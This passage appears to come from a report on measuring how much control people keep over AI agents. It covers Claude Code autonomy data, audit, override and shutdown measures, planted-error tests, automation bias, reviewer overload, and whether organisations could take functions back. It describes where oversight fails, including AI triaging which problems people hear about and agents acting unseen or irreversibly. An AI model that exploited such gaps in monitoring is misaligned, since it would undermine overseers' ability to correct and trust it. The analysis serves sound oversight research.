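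Duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy. Anthropic's fast mode produces output 2.5 times as quickly, so a 45-minute turn would take 18 minutes if its length depended only on output speed, even though the user had delegated the same work. Running several copies of Claude in parallel would also shorten a turn, while a slow test could lengthen it without Claude making any additional decisions.

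Other firms can calculate such durations without Anthropic's data. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch calculates them from the records Claude Code produces on the customer's side and links them to activity on GitHub, where developers store and share code.

Anthropic concludes that users give Claude less autonomy than it could handle. The longest turns lengthened gradually instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people were also changing how they used existing models. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That estimate measures the model's capability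 rather than how much work users delegate to it.

The staff figures are the strongest part of this argument because they link less intervention to better results. They don't show that ordinary users could safely intervene as little, since Anthropic's employees know the product unusually well. A 50% success rate also might be impressive in a test but unacceptable for changes to a bank's payment system.

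### More automatic approval and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let every action go ahead without approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

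Anthropic interprets this as a change in the kind of oversight. New users check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The software developer Simon Willison doubts that step-by-step approval is safe, because people tire of clicking "OK" every few steps. He prefers an automatic check of each action, although the one he discusses would have let through 11% of the cases in a test.

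The two trends fit this interpretation but don't prove it, because they may come from different sessions. For example, experienced users might turn on automatic approval in 40% of sessions and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If every session had the same number of turns, they would interrupt 9% of turns overall. To show active monitoring, Anthropic would have to report the interruption rate for the automatically approved sessions alone.

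Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14%, users had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these proportions hold for all users, experienced users interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns, and new users in about 1.6%.

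The differences between new and experienced users may also partly reflect selection rather than habit. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, or may take on harder projects that need more correction.

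Whether oversight has weakened depends on which errors people can still stop. Someone who watches Claude rewrite a program can interrupt it after a minute and restore the old version, and she may notice a bad plan that she would have missed while approving each edit. But she can't interrupt Claude in time if it deletes a customer database in less than a second. The change Anthropic describes is plausibly just a different method of oversight when the work is reversible software work, where tests reveal many mistakes. People do lose control if they stop approving irreversible actions in advance, unless another safeguard blocks those actions.

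Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it stops for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Its reasons for stopping match the user roles in the five-level scale fairly well. About 35% of its stops are to offer a choice between approaches and 13% are to clarify a vague request, which makes the user a consultant. Another 12% are to request missing credentials or access and 11% are to seek approval, which makes the user an approver. The same tool can therefore move between levels over a short period.

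These stops give people more say over the result, but the software determines when they happen. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment. A user who relies on Claude's questions won't hear about choices that Claude doesn't recognize, which gives Claude some agenda control.

### A million actions by other companies' agents

Claude Code is mainly a tool for programmers, so for a wider view Anthropic's study also sampled 998,481 *tool calls* (single uses of a tool) from the API that companies use to run their own agents on Claude. Claude estimated each call's role in the customer's system from the surrounding text. About 80% of calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

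The 73% is an upper limit. Anthropic's check of the labels found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but that it sometimes found involvement where there was none, because the text often contains something a person wrote even though nobody is directing the agent. For example, if a company's agent sorts complaints overnight, customers wrote the complaints, but no one may be supervising the sorting. The estimate could miss a reviewer who checks the result later, outside the part of the system Anthropic can see.

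Human involvement was less common in more complex work. It appeared in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic thinks this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. An average over all calls therefore overstates human involvement in complex work.

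Only 0.8% of the sampled actions were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic also had to judge each call in isolation, so it could miss harm that results from several calls together. For example, an agent might change a supplier's bank details, which someone could change back, and a later call might send a payment to the wrong account. Because the sample consists of calls, an agent that edits files 500 times counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single large payment. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls.

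Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, where high autonomy means that the agent appeared to act independently of explicit instructions. Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Responding to fires and giving safety information | 5.2 | 3.6 |
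| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Agents often had high autonomy in work where little could go wrong, so an average autonomy score is a poor measure of how much control an organisation has handed over. Few groups of actions scored high on both autonomy and risk, and Anthropic believes that many of them were security tests. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions.

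### Autonomy as room for judgement

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index rates how much Claude decides by itself on another scale, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations and translations score lowest because the request largely determines the answer. Apps, games and presentations score highest because they involve many choices the user hasn't specified.

Claude Code sessions scored an average of 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat or Cowork, and they scored higher for 26 of the 31 types of output. About two-thirds of the gap, or 0.25 points, arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when they produced the same type of output, and the rest because they produced different types. Claude Code users also have more powerful models on average, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because a gap of 0.26 points remained among sessions that ran on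 Sonnet models.

Claude assigned these scores too, and they can't be converted into the five user roles. A user who reviews every slide of a presentation may still leave most of its content to Claude, which would result in a high score for judgement. An agent that translates a million product descriptions unattended would score low on the Economic Index but reach L5 on the scale by Feng and colleagues. Reporting both measures would show how many choices people hand over and how closely they supervise the work.

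### Inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories are the extreme case of delegation to AI agents, because their employees get new models first, know how to use them and mostly do work that a computer can test. How much they delegate may indicate what other software firms will do later, but it is a poor estimate of how much a hospital or a tax office delegates today.

The best-known figures are shares of code written by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated over a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted.

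The share of code an AI writes measures who produced the code, but not who controls it. Anthropic found that Claude made most of the execution decisions in Claude Code sessions but under a third of the planning decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that people still review the code. If Anthropic stopped reviewing it, people would have much less control over the code, but Claude's share would still be 80%.

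Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring who directs the work. By this index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading corresponds to a level called AL4, at which Claude still works under human supervision, so the 26% is not a share of unsupervised research. On the five-level scale, supervised work could be L3, L4 or L5, depending on whether the supervisor advises, approves or only watches.

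Despite the rise, people may also be leading at least as much research as before, because Claude may be leading projects that would not otherwise have existed. Publishing the amounts of research as well as the percentages would show whether Claude has taken over research that people used to lead or added to the total.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The figure measures how long agents run, so a researcher who keeps four agents running all day adds four days of agent work, even if the agents only repeat the same mistake.

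According to the same report, over about six months people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI takes this as evidence that agents still need significant steering. But the count doesn't distinguish a one-word reply from a new research plan, or show which tasks would have succeeded without the intervention. It also leaves out failed tasks, where more help might have changed the outcome.

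High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* concludes that the system resembles a "parallel execution layer" around human researchers more than an independent scientist. That fits OpenAI's statement that people set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Still, the amount of text is a weak measure of influence over plans, because a recommendation to abandon a line of research may take one sentence while the code for a single experiment takes thousands of words.

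Some of the change at OpenAI is visible outside the agents' own records. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding regular sessions to help them with experiments. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone.

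The laboratories produced all of these figures themselves, using their own definitions and often their own models to label the work. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI reached its research-intern goal "according to its own metrics", and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Laboratories, like firms that answer surveys, may have reasons to overstate or understate how much they delegate to AI.

In an outside review, METR (2026) examined the argument about the risk from automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used Anthropic's model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. The same objection applies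 to any measure that registers change only when agents reach the highest autonomy level.

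## Whether people can audit and override AI decisions

A bank that lets an AI agent pay out loans can still control its lending if it can audit, override and shut down the agent. *Audit* here means reconstructing what an AI system did and why, *override* means reversing one of its decisions, and *shutdown* means stopping the system. A bank can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might keep perfect records of payments it cannot recover.

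### A measure for each ability

| Ability | Measure | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Share of randomly chosen decisions that an outsider can reconstruct from the records within a fixed time | An auditor draws 100 loan decisions and tries to explain each one |
| Override | Catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that people notice and reverse | Officers reverse some of the loans the agent should have refused, and some of its wrongful refusals |
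| Shutdown | Time from the order to stop until the system's last action, and the number of actions in between | A manager orders an unannounced stop on a working day |

An auditor reviewing an AI agent's loan decisions at a bank has to draw them at random, because the bank would probably offer her the best-documented ones. To find out what the agent did, she needs a log of its actions and the documents it read. Finding out why is harder, because a fixed program follows a rule she can look up, but a language model can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't match what determined its output. If the agent's explanation for refusing a loan is that the applicant has been in her job only three months, the auditor can change that to three years and rerun the case. If the agent still refuses, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

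She can do this only if the bank has kept the same version of the model, its instructions and the original file. A bank that rents its model may be unable to repeat old decisions once the supplier retires that version. The lender that refused OQ a loan would have failed such an audit from the start, because SCHUFA kept the factors behind her score secret.

Shutdown is the easiest of the three to test, but organisations seem to report mostly what they believe rather than what they have tested. Most of EY's respondents said they could halt an agent immediately, which could mean within a second or within a few hours. If an agent makes 600 payments an hour and the bank needs 20 minutes to find the person with the right password, 200 more payments go out after someone notices the problem.

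### Why an override rate can mislead

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them wrong. Reviewers reverse 100 decisions, so the override rate is 1%. The rate would be the same whether they corrected 100 errors or overturned 100 correct decisions, so it doesn't measure how well they oversee the system.

| | Every override hits an error | Overrides fall at random |
|---|---|---|
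| Wrong decisions reversed | 100 | 2 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 0 | 98 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 100 | 296 |

The bottom row assumes that each case has only two possible outcomes, so reversing a correct decision makes it wrong. Reviewers who reverse decisions at random then leave more wrong decisions than they found. Someone who knew only the override rate could not tell whether the reviewers had halved the number of errors or increased it by almost half.

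The catch rate depends on two other quantities:

catch rate = override rate × share of overrides that correct an error ÷ AI's error rate

If the AI's error rate is known, dividing the override rate by it gives an upper limit on the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that people correct. For example, if people override 1% of decisions and the AI gets 2% wrong, the catch rate is at most 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 50%, which it reaches only if every override corrects an error.

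Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose a better model makes 20 errors instead of 200 over the same number of decisions, and reviewers still catch half. Overrides fall from 100 to 10. The override rate has dropped by 90% even though reviewers are as good at catching errors as before, so the drop could be mistaken for growing deference to the AI.

Measuring whether people can audit and override AI decisions requires deciding what counts as an error. A payment to the wrong account is clearly an error, but two experienced officials may reach different conclusions from the same disability claim file without either being wrong.

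### Three ways to estimate the catch rate

A *planted error* is a case with a known mistake that a tester slips into the reviewers' normal work. At the bank, the tester could invent 50 applicants whose loans any careful officer would refuse, attach an AI recommendation to approve them, and count how many the officers stop. Officers who catch half of all errors would stop about 25, while officers who reverse decisions at random would probably stop one or none. Fifty cases are enough to tell these two groups apart, but stopping 25 of 50 is consistent with a true catch rate of anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

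Planted errors have to be rare, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping everyday objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A test in which half the loans are bad would therefore make loan officers look more alert than they are. If 2% of real cases are bad, adding 50 planted cases to 10,000 real ones raises the share of bad cases only to about 2.5%.

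The same effect makes it harder to oversee a good AI system. According to a Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia, employees who work with a reliable system for months learn that checking rarely changes the result. When the system fails, their employer expects them to step in and holds them responsible for the mistake. Planted errors can counteract this effect as well as measure it, because reviewers who occasionally find an error have a reason to keep looking.

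Time per case is easier to collect, because most software already records it. It is most useful for showing that a reviewer did not read the whole file. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word file takes eight minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it after 30 seconds has read at most a sixteenth of it. A long time is weaker evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Comparing times across cases can help, because reviewers who weigh the evidence should spend longer on difficult cases than on easy ones. If they spend 40 seconds on every case, they are probably not reading much.

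In *independent re-decision*, a second reviewer decides a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation. This finds errors that no tester thought to plant. But people normally disagree with each other in some cases too. If the second reviewer disagrees with the AI in 12% of cases and with another independent reviewer in 10%, most of the 12% may be ordinary differences of judgement.

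Estimating the catch rate through re-decision also requires a large sample. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a sample of 500 contains about ten errors, too few to tell whether reviewers catch 30% or 60%. An office could use re-decision to learn what kinds of mistakes the AI makes, and then plant more mistakes of those kinds.

### Errors that people notice but don't correct

A commenter on the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* thinks planted-error tests would probably catch many failures of oversight, but objects that testers will focus on failures they expect and can easily stage. The tests also don't account for institutional obstacles to acting on an error, since an organisation may be unwilling to respond because it fears liability, or may identify the error correctly but respond slowly.

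The catch rate is the share of AI errors that reviewers both notice and reverse. If they notice 80% of errors but reverse only a quarter of those, the catch rate is 20%, and training them to read more carefully would barely raise it. Reviewers may also behave differently in a test, because flagging a decision on an invented loan has no consequences for the bank, while reversing a real decision may mean an angry customer, a missed target or an admission that last month's decisions were wrong too.

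An organisation could measure separately whether staff notice the AI's errors and whether those errors get corrected. It could ask reviewers anonymously, after the fact, which of a set of approved cases they had doubts about. It could also record how many of the real errors reported by staff it corrected, and how long that took. If a bank's officers report 100 wrongful refusals a month and only ten lead to a new decision, the officers are noticing errors but have little power to override them.

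### Police, job centres and a health insurer

Spain's VioGén system shows how much an outsider can learn from an override rate. Police officers who receive a report of domestic violence fill in a questionnaire, and the software estimates the risk of another attack, which affects how much protection the woman gets. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas Foundation, 2022) reports that officers kept the software's score in 95% of cases. They could raise the score but not lower it, so they could correct only underestimates of risk.

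*An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her.* (New York Times, 2024) cites a judicial review of 98 homicides of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had scored 55 of them at low or negligible risk. That is evidence of serious errors that nobody corrected, but it doesn't show what share of the system's errors officers correct. If most women who report violence receive one of the two lowest scores, many deaths will occur in that group even when the software ranks risk fairly well. Measuring the share corrected would require a set of cases in which the score was too low, including those where an officer raised it and the woman survived. Those cases are hard to identify because, when protection works, there is no homicide to show that the original score was too low.

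From 2014, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital-rights group Panoptykon, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. If the software had misclassified only 5% of people, clerks could have corrected at most 12% of its errors. Suggested reasons for the low figure included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. A test that deliberately planted errors could have detected the effects of time pressure and trust in the computer, but it could not have distinguished clerks who missed an error from those who noticed it and were afraid to change the profile.

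People eventually overrode the Polish system through a court rather than through clerks' decisions in individual cases. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government had regulated the profiling without a proper legal basis, and the government abolished the system the following year. A measure limited to individual cases would have recorded almost no human correction in this period and missed the court's intervention.

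ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared each patient's diagnosis with the treatment and flagged mismatches, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and described the program as simple sorting technology that helps it pay doctors faster.

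Nobody can examine a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures are no evidence of medical judgement. This doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong, because a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment may be enough for refusal under a policy, in which case reading the file would have changed nothing. The program also seems to have applied fixed rules written by people, so the authority the doctors lost went largely to whoever drew up the list of acceptable pairs of diagnosis and treatment, as happened with Dutch student grants.

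In each of these organisations, a named person could change the result. The recorded overrides and review times give good reason to doubt that this happened often enough, but only the evidence on Cigna is strong enough to rule out careful review.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many governments require a person to oversee the algorithms they use. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they have two faults. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies require. They tend to defer to algorithms, and when they do overrule them, they often make the outcome less accurate. Second, the policies as a result make it easier to introduce bad algorithms, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the official who can overrule the system. If something goes wrong,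 the blame falls on that official instead of on the people who chose the system.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to review and reject the plan. Under this rule, the Polish labour ministry would have had to test whether clerks corrected wrong profiles before relying on them to do so.

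His argument concerns whether oversight works under the conditions that agencies provide. It would be much weaker against an agency whose reviewers were measured catching 80% of errors. It also doesn't settle what to do when an unaided official would make more mistakes than the algorithm and its weak overseer together.

### When overseers correct AI

Several experiments since then support Green's pessimism, including some with professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

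An explanation from an AI gives the overseer something to check, but it does not always help them catch the AI's errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed 73% of the described cases correctly without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. It fell by 9 points when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had led to its prediction, which was not a significant improvement. The highlighted areas sometimes had nothing to do with the disease, which should have warned the clinicians.

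Overseers don't seem to be much better at noticing unfairness. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that didn't. This is consistent with the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

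Oversight worked, at least partly, at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow incorrect scores than correct ones, even when departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

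The fault had the effect of a planted-error test on real cases, although nobody planned it, so this result is more relevant than most laboratory evidence. The hotline staff had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, which gave them information independent of the score that participants in experiments usually lack. They still followed some of the wrong scores, so the study is evidence that staff can make useful corrections but not that they have reliable control.

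Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Most of the experiments measured overall performance, not how often people caught the AI's mistakes. A person who performs worse than the AI on average could still be valuable if she intervened only to stop its rare, disastrous mistakes.

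That condition will be harder to meet as AI systems improve. The overseer will have fewer errors to find, less practice in finding them and more reason to doubt herself when she disagrees with the system. She may also lose the skill to decide cases without it.

### What organisations believe they can see

Reviewers can correct only decisions they know about, and surveys of company security staff suggest that many AI actions go unseen. In 2026 the security company Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore claimed visibility without being able to see and audit every action.

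The two answers are compatible. A company may know that its agent has access to the customer database but have no record of which customers' details the agent changed last Tuesday. The 49% figure is the relevant one for an audit in the sense used here, but it may be too high. It is based on claims about what companies could do, and a company that can see every action may still be unable to explain them.

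In the same survey, 70% of organisations said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live computer system with nobody checking its work. 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

Illumio sells software that restricts what each part of a company's network can reach, so it has an interest in these results. One of its vice-presidents advises companies to list the few things an agent needs to do and block everything else. Respondents mostly agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter named explicit limits on what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other control. Illumio has good reason to publicise that finding. The gap between the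 84% and the 49% is harder to dismiss as marketing because the same people gave both answers, although Illumio's choice of questions could still have widened it.

Other surveys show a similar gap. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, while 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. If both figures refer to the same respondents, at least half of them were highly confident despite these discoveries. Some may have become confident because they had just searched for unknown agents.

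OODA Loop reports a survey of 919 executives and practitioners by Gravitee, another software vendor. In the survey, 82% of executives believed their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions, but only 21% of organisations could see what their agents were doing while the agents ran. The first figure covers only executives, so subtracting one from the other would be wrong. Executives may know less about the agents than the people who run them.

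Reviewers' workload also depends on what companies do when an agent exceeds its limits. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 38% require a person to approve such an action, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block it automatically. Blocking needs no attention from reviewers at the time. A log entry helps with an audit but doesn't stop the action. Approval can prevent harm, but only if the reviewer has time to consider the request.

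AI laboratories, like companies that buy their agents from others, have had delays in finding out what their agents did. By the laboratories' own accounts, these delays ranged from about a week to possibly several months in the incidents of summer 2026.

### Six agent hours for every human hour

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published in October 2026, has the best available figures on how much agent output there is to check. Across the whole company, the ratio of interactive agent hours to employees' hours was six to one in August. In research departments it was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The six-to-one figure leaves out agents that run entirely by themselves, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

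If an employee spent all day checking her agents, a ratio of six to one would leave her ten minutes for each hour of agent work. At 19 to one, she would have just over three minutes. However, Astera's *В Anthropic доля начинающих технических специалистов снизилась до 9%* reports that agent hours include computation and tool use, and that Anthropic warns against equating them with useful human work. For example, an agent may spend an hour running tests and produce only one line that matters.

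The amount of text shows the burden more directly. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produce. According to *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), they took the average output of a session, converted it to words at 0.75 words per token (the unit of text a language model processes), and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

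| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Sales | 35 | 88% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At the assumed reading speed, 424 hours corresponds to more than six million words a week per person. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2% of that. As Hochstein points out, a week has only 168 hours, so the engineer couldn't finish even by reading nonstop.

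People don't need to read everything that AI produces. An agent may print thousands of lines while it searches for a fault and then change two of them, and people can skip most of that output, just as a manager doesn't read every draft her staff throw away. The estimate therefore overstates how much people have to read. It also understates how long the important parts take, because it assumes ordinary prose, which people can read faster than they can check a contract or code.

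The study's other main figure seems to support the opposite conclusion. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). This could mean that people still control the work, since the agents can't continue without them, and that the company gives up a great deal of possible output to keep its employees in charge.

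But the time agents spend waiting for a person doesn't measure how much attention that person gives them. Suppose an engineer runs ten sessions at once for a 40-hour week, and the agents work for 80 of the 400 session hours and wait for her during the other 320. She has at most 40 hours to give them, so at least seven-eighths of the waiting passes without her attention. When she does reply, the record may show only that she typed "yes" after a long delay. Agents can therefore need her approval to proceed even when she doesn't have time to check what she is approving.

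Both readings could be right for different decisions. People may examine the choice of a project closely and approve its hundredth code change without looking at it. The Claude Code data on automatic approval and interruptions suggest a shift of this kind among experienced users. This would be a sensible use of limited attention if the most important requests reached people first, but Hochstein doubts that they do. He quotes an engineer who compares the agents to children who call for help with equal urgency whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. An employee who can't tell these requests apart has to look at all of them or guess which ones matter.

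Staff have responded by managing the agents in bulk. They write standing instructions, build displays that show what the agents are doing, and have one agent sort other agents' requests or review their output. This *meta-work* rose from 10% of their interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% among infrastructure teams. It saves staff attention, but it also lets AI determine which problems people hear about.

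An AI reviewer provides less protection if it misses the same errors as the AI it reviews. Two reviewers that each catch half of all errors will together catch 75% if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if they miss the same errors. Two copies of one model may miss nearly the same errors, so a planted-error test should cover the whole chain of agents and people, including the agent that decides what to pass on.

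The study contains some evidence about quality. It compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no significant difference in how much of each was deleted or reversed within 90 days. The comparison is well designed, and people often notice faulty code because it fails a test or annoys a user. But this measure is a kind of override rate, and the rates would also be equal if both kinds of code contained errors that nobody had found yet, or if agents' errors were more subtle and took longer than 90 days to surface.

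Anthropic has a stake in the study's findings. Two of the four researchers are its economists, and it benefits if readers conclude that its agents do a great deal of work. It is also an unusual employer. The study draws on internal records and 17 interviews, and according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, it includes a warning that many of the company's practices can't be replicated across the economy. A tax office with a tenth of the agents per employee would have far less of their work to read, but it might also have fewer people who could understand it.

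Outsiders may be able to check some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how well they oversee their agents' actions, AI's share of research, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. With that access, the evaluators could plant faulty changes among the agents' real ones and count how many are stopped by a person.

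## Whether people could take a function back

Reversibility is whether people could take a function back within a useful time and without too much expense or disruption. It can differ greatly between organisations that use AI equally often. Suppose a benefits office lets an AI system decide 95% of its claims, but every official still spends a few days a month deciding claims by hand, and the office has shown that it could manage without the system within a week. The officials could take the work back if they disliked the system's decisions.

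A second office uses AI only for the 5% of claims that involve pension rights from several countries. The officials who knew the rules for these claims have retired, and nobody else has learned them. This office has automated far less than the first, but it has lost control of the part it handed over. If the supplier raises its price or refuses to correct an error, the office must accept this or stop deciding those claims. An off-switch wouldn't help much, because claims would keep arriving and nobody could decide them.

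### What to measure

Reversibility has at least five parts that an organisation can measure.

| Part | What the benefits office would record |
|---|---|
| Time to restore human operation | Working days from the order to stop using the system until officials are deciding claims |
| Share of output kept meanwhile | Claims decided without the system, divided by claims decided in a normal period |
| People still able to do the work | Officials who can decide a set of test claims correctly from the original documents |
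| Cost of replacing the system | Hiring, training, software and contract penalties, plus the cost of delays to claimants |
| Legal power | Who can order the change, and who can block it |

How quickly people would need to take a function back depends on the function. An emergency call centre has minutes, while a student grants agency may have weeks. Job titles are a poor guide to how many people can still do the work, because an official who has spent three years approving AI recommendations may still be called a caseworker but no longer be able to decide a case without the AI.

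Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations "benchmark reversibility capacity", or assess whether they could restore human decision-making if the loss of human agency accelerated. To keep this capacity, organisations would have to maintain expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for human deliberation. Boudreaux told RAND that people might lack the skills to take back control even if they had the opportunity, and that removing AI from many decision-making structures would be costly and complex.

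Moon and Boudreaux also mention political standing, which is harder to measure. For example, claimants used to getting decisions within an hour might oppose returning to officials who take three weeks.

### Whether experienced people lose their skills

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, as part of a trial, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the examinations that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

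The doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it.

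Other changes may explain some of the fall. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the extra work may have left doctors more tired or with less time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

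With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still a lower rate than they had achieved by themselves before. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If it is real, either the doctors relied on the AI so much that they did worse with it than they once had alone, or something else, such as workload, lowered detection in all examinations.

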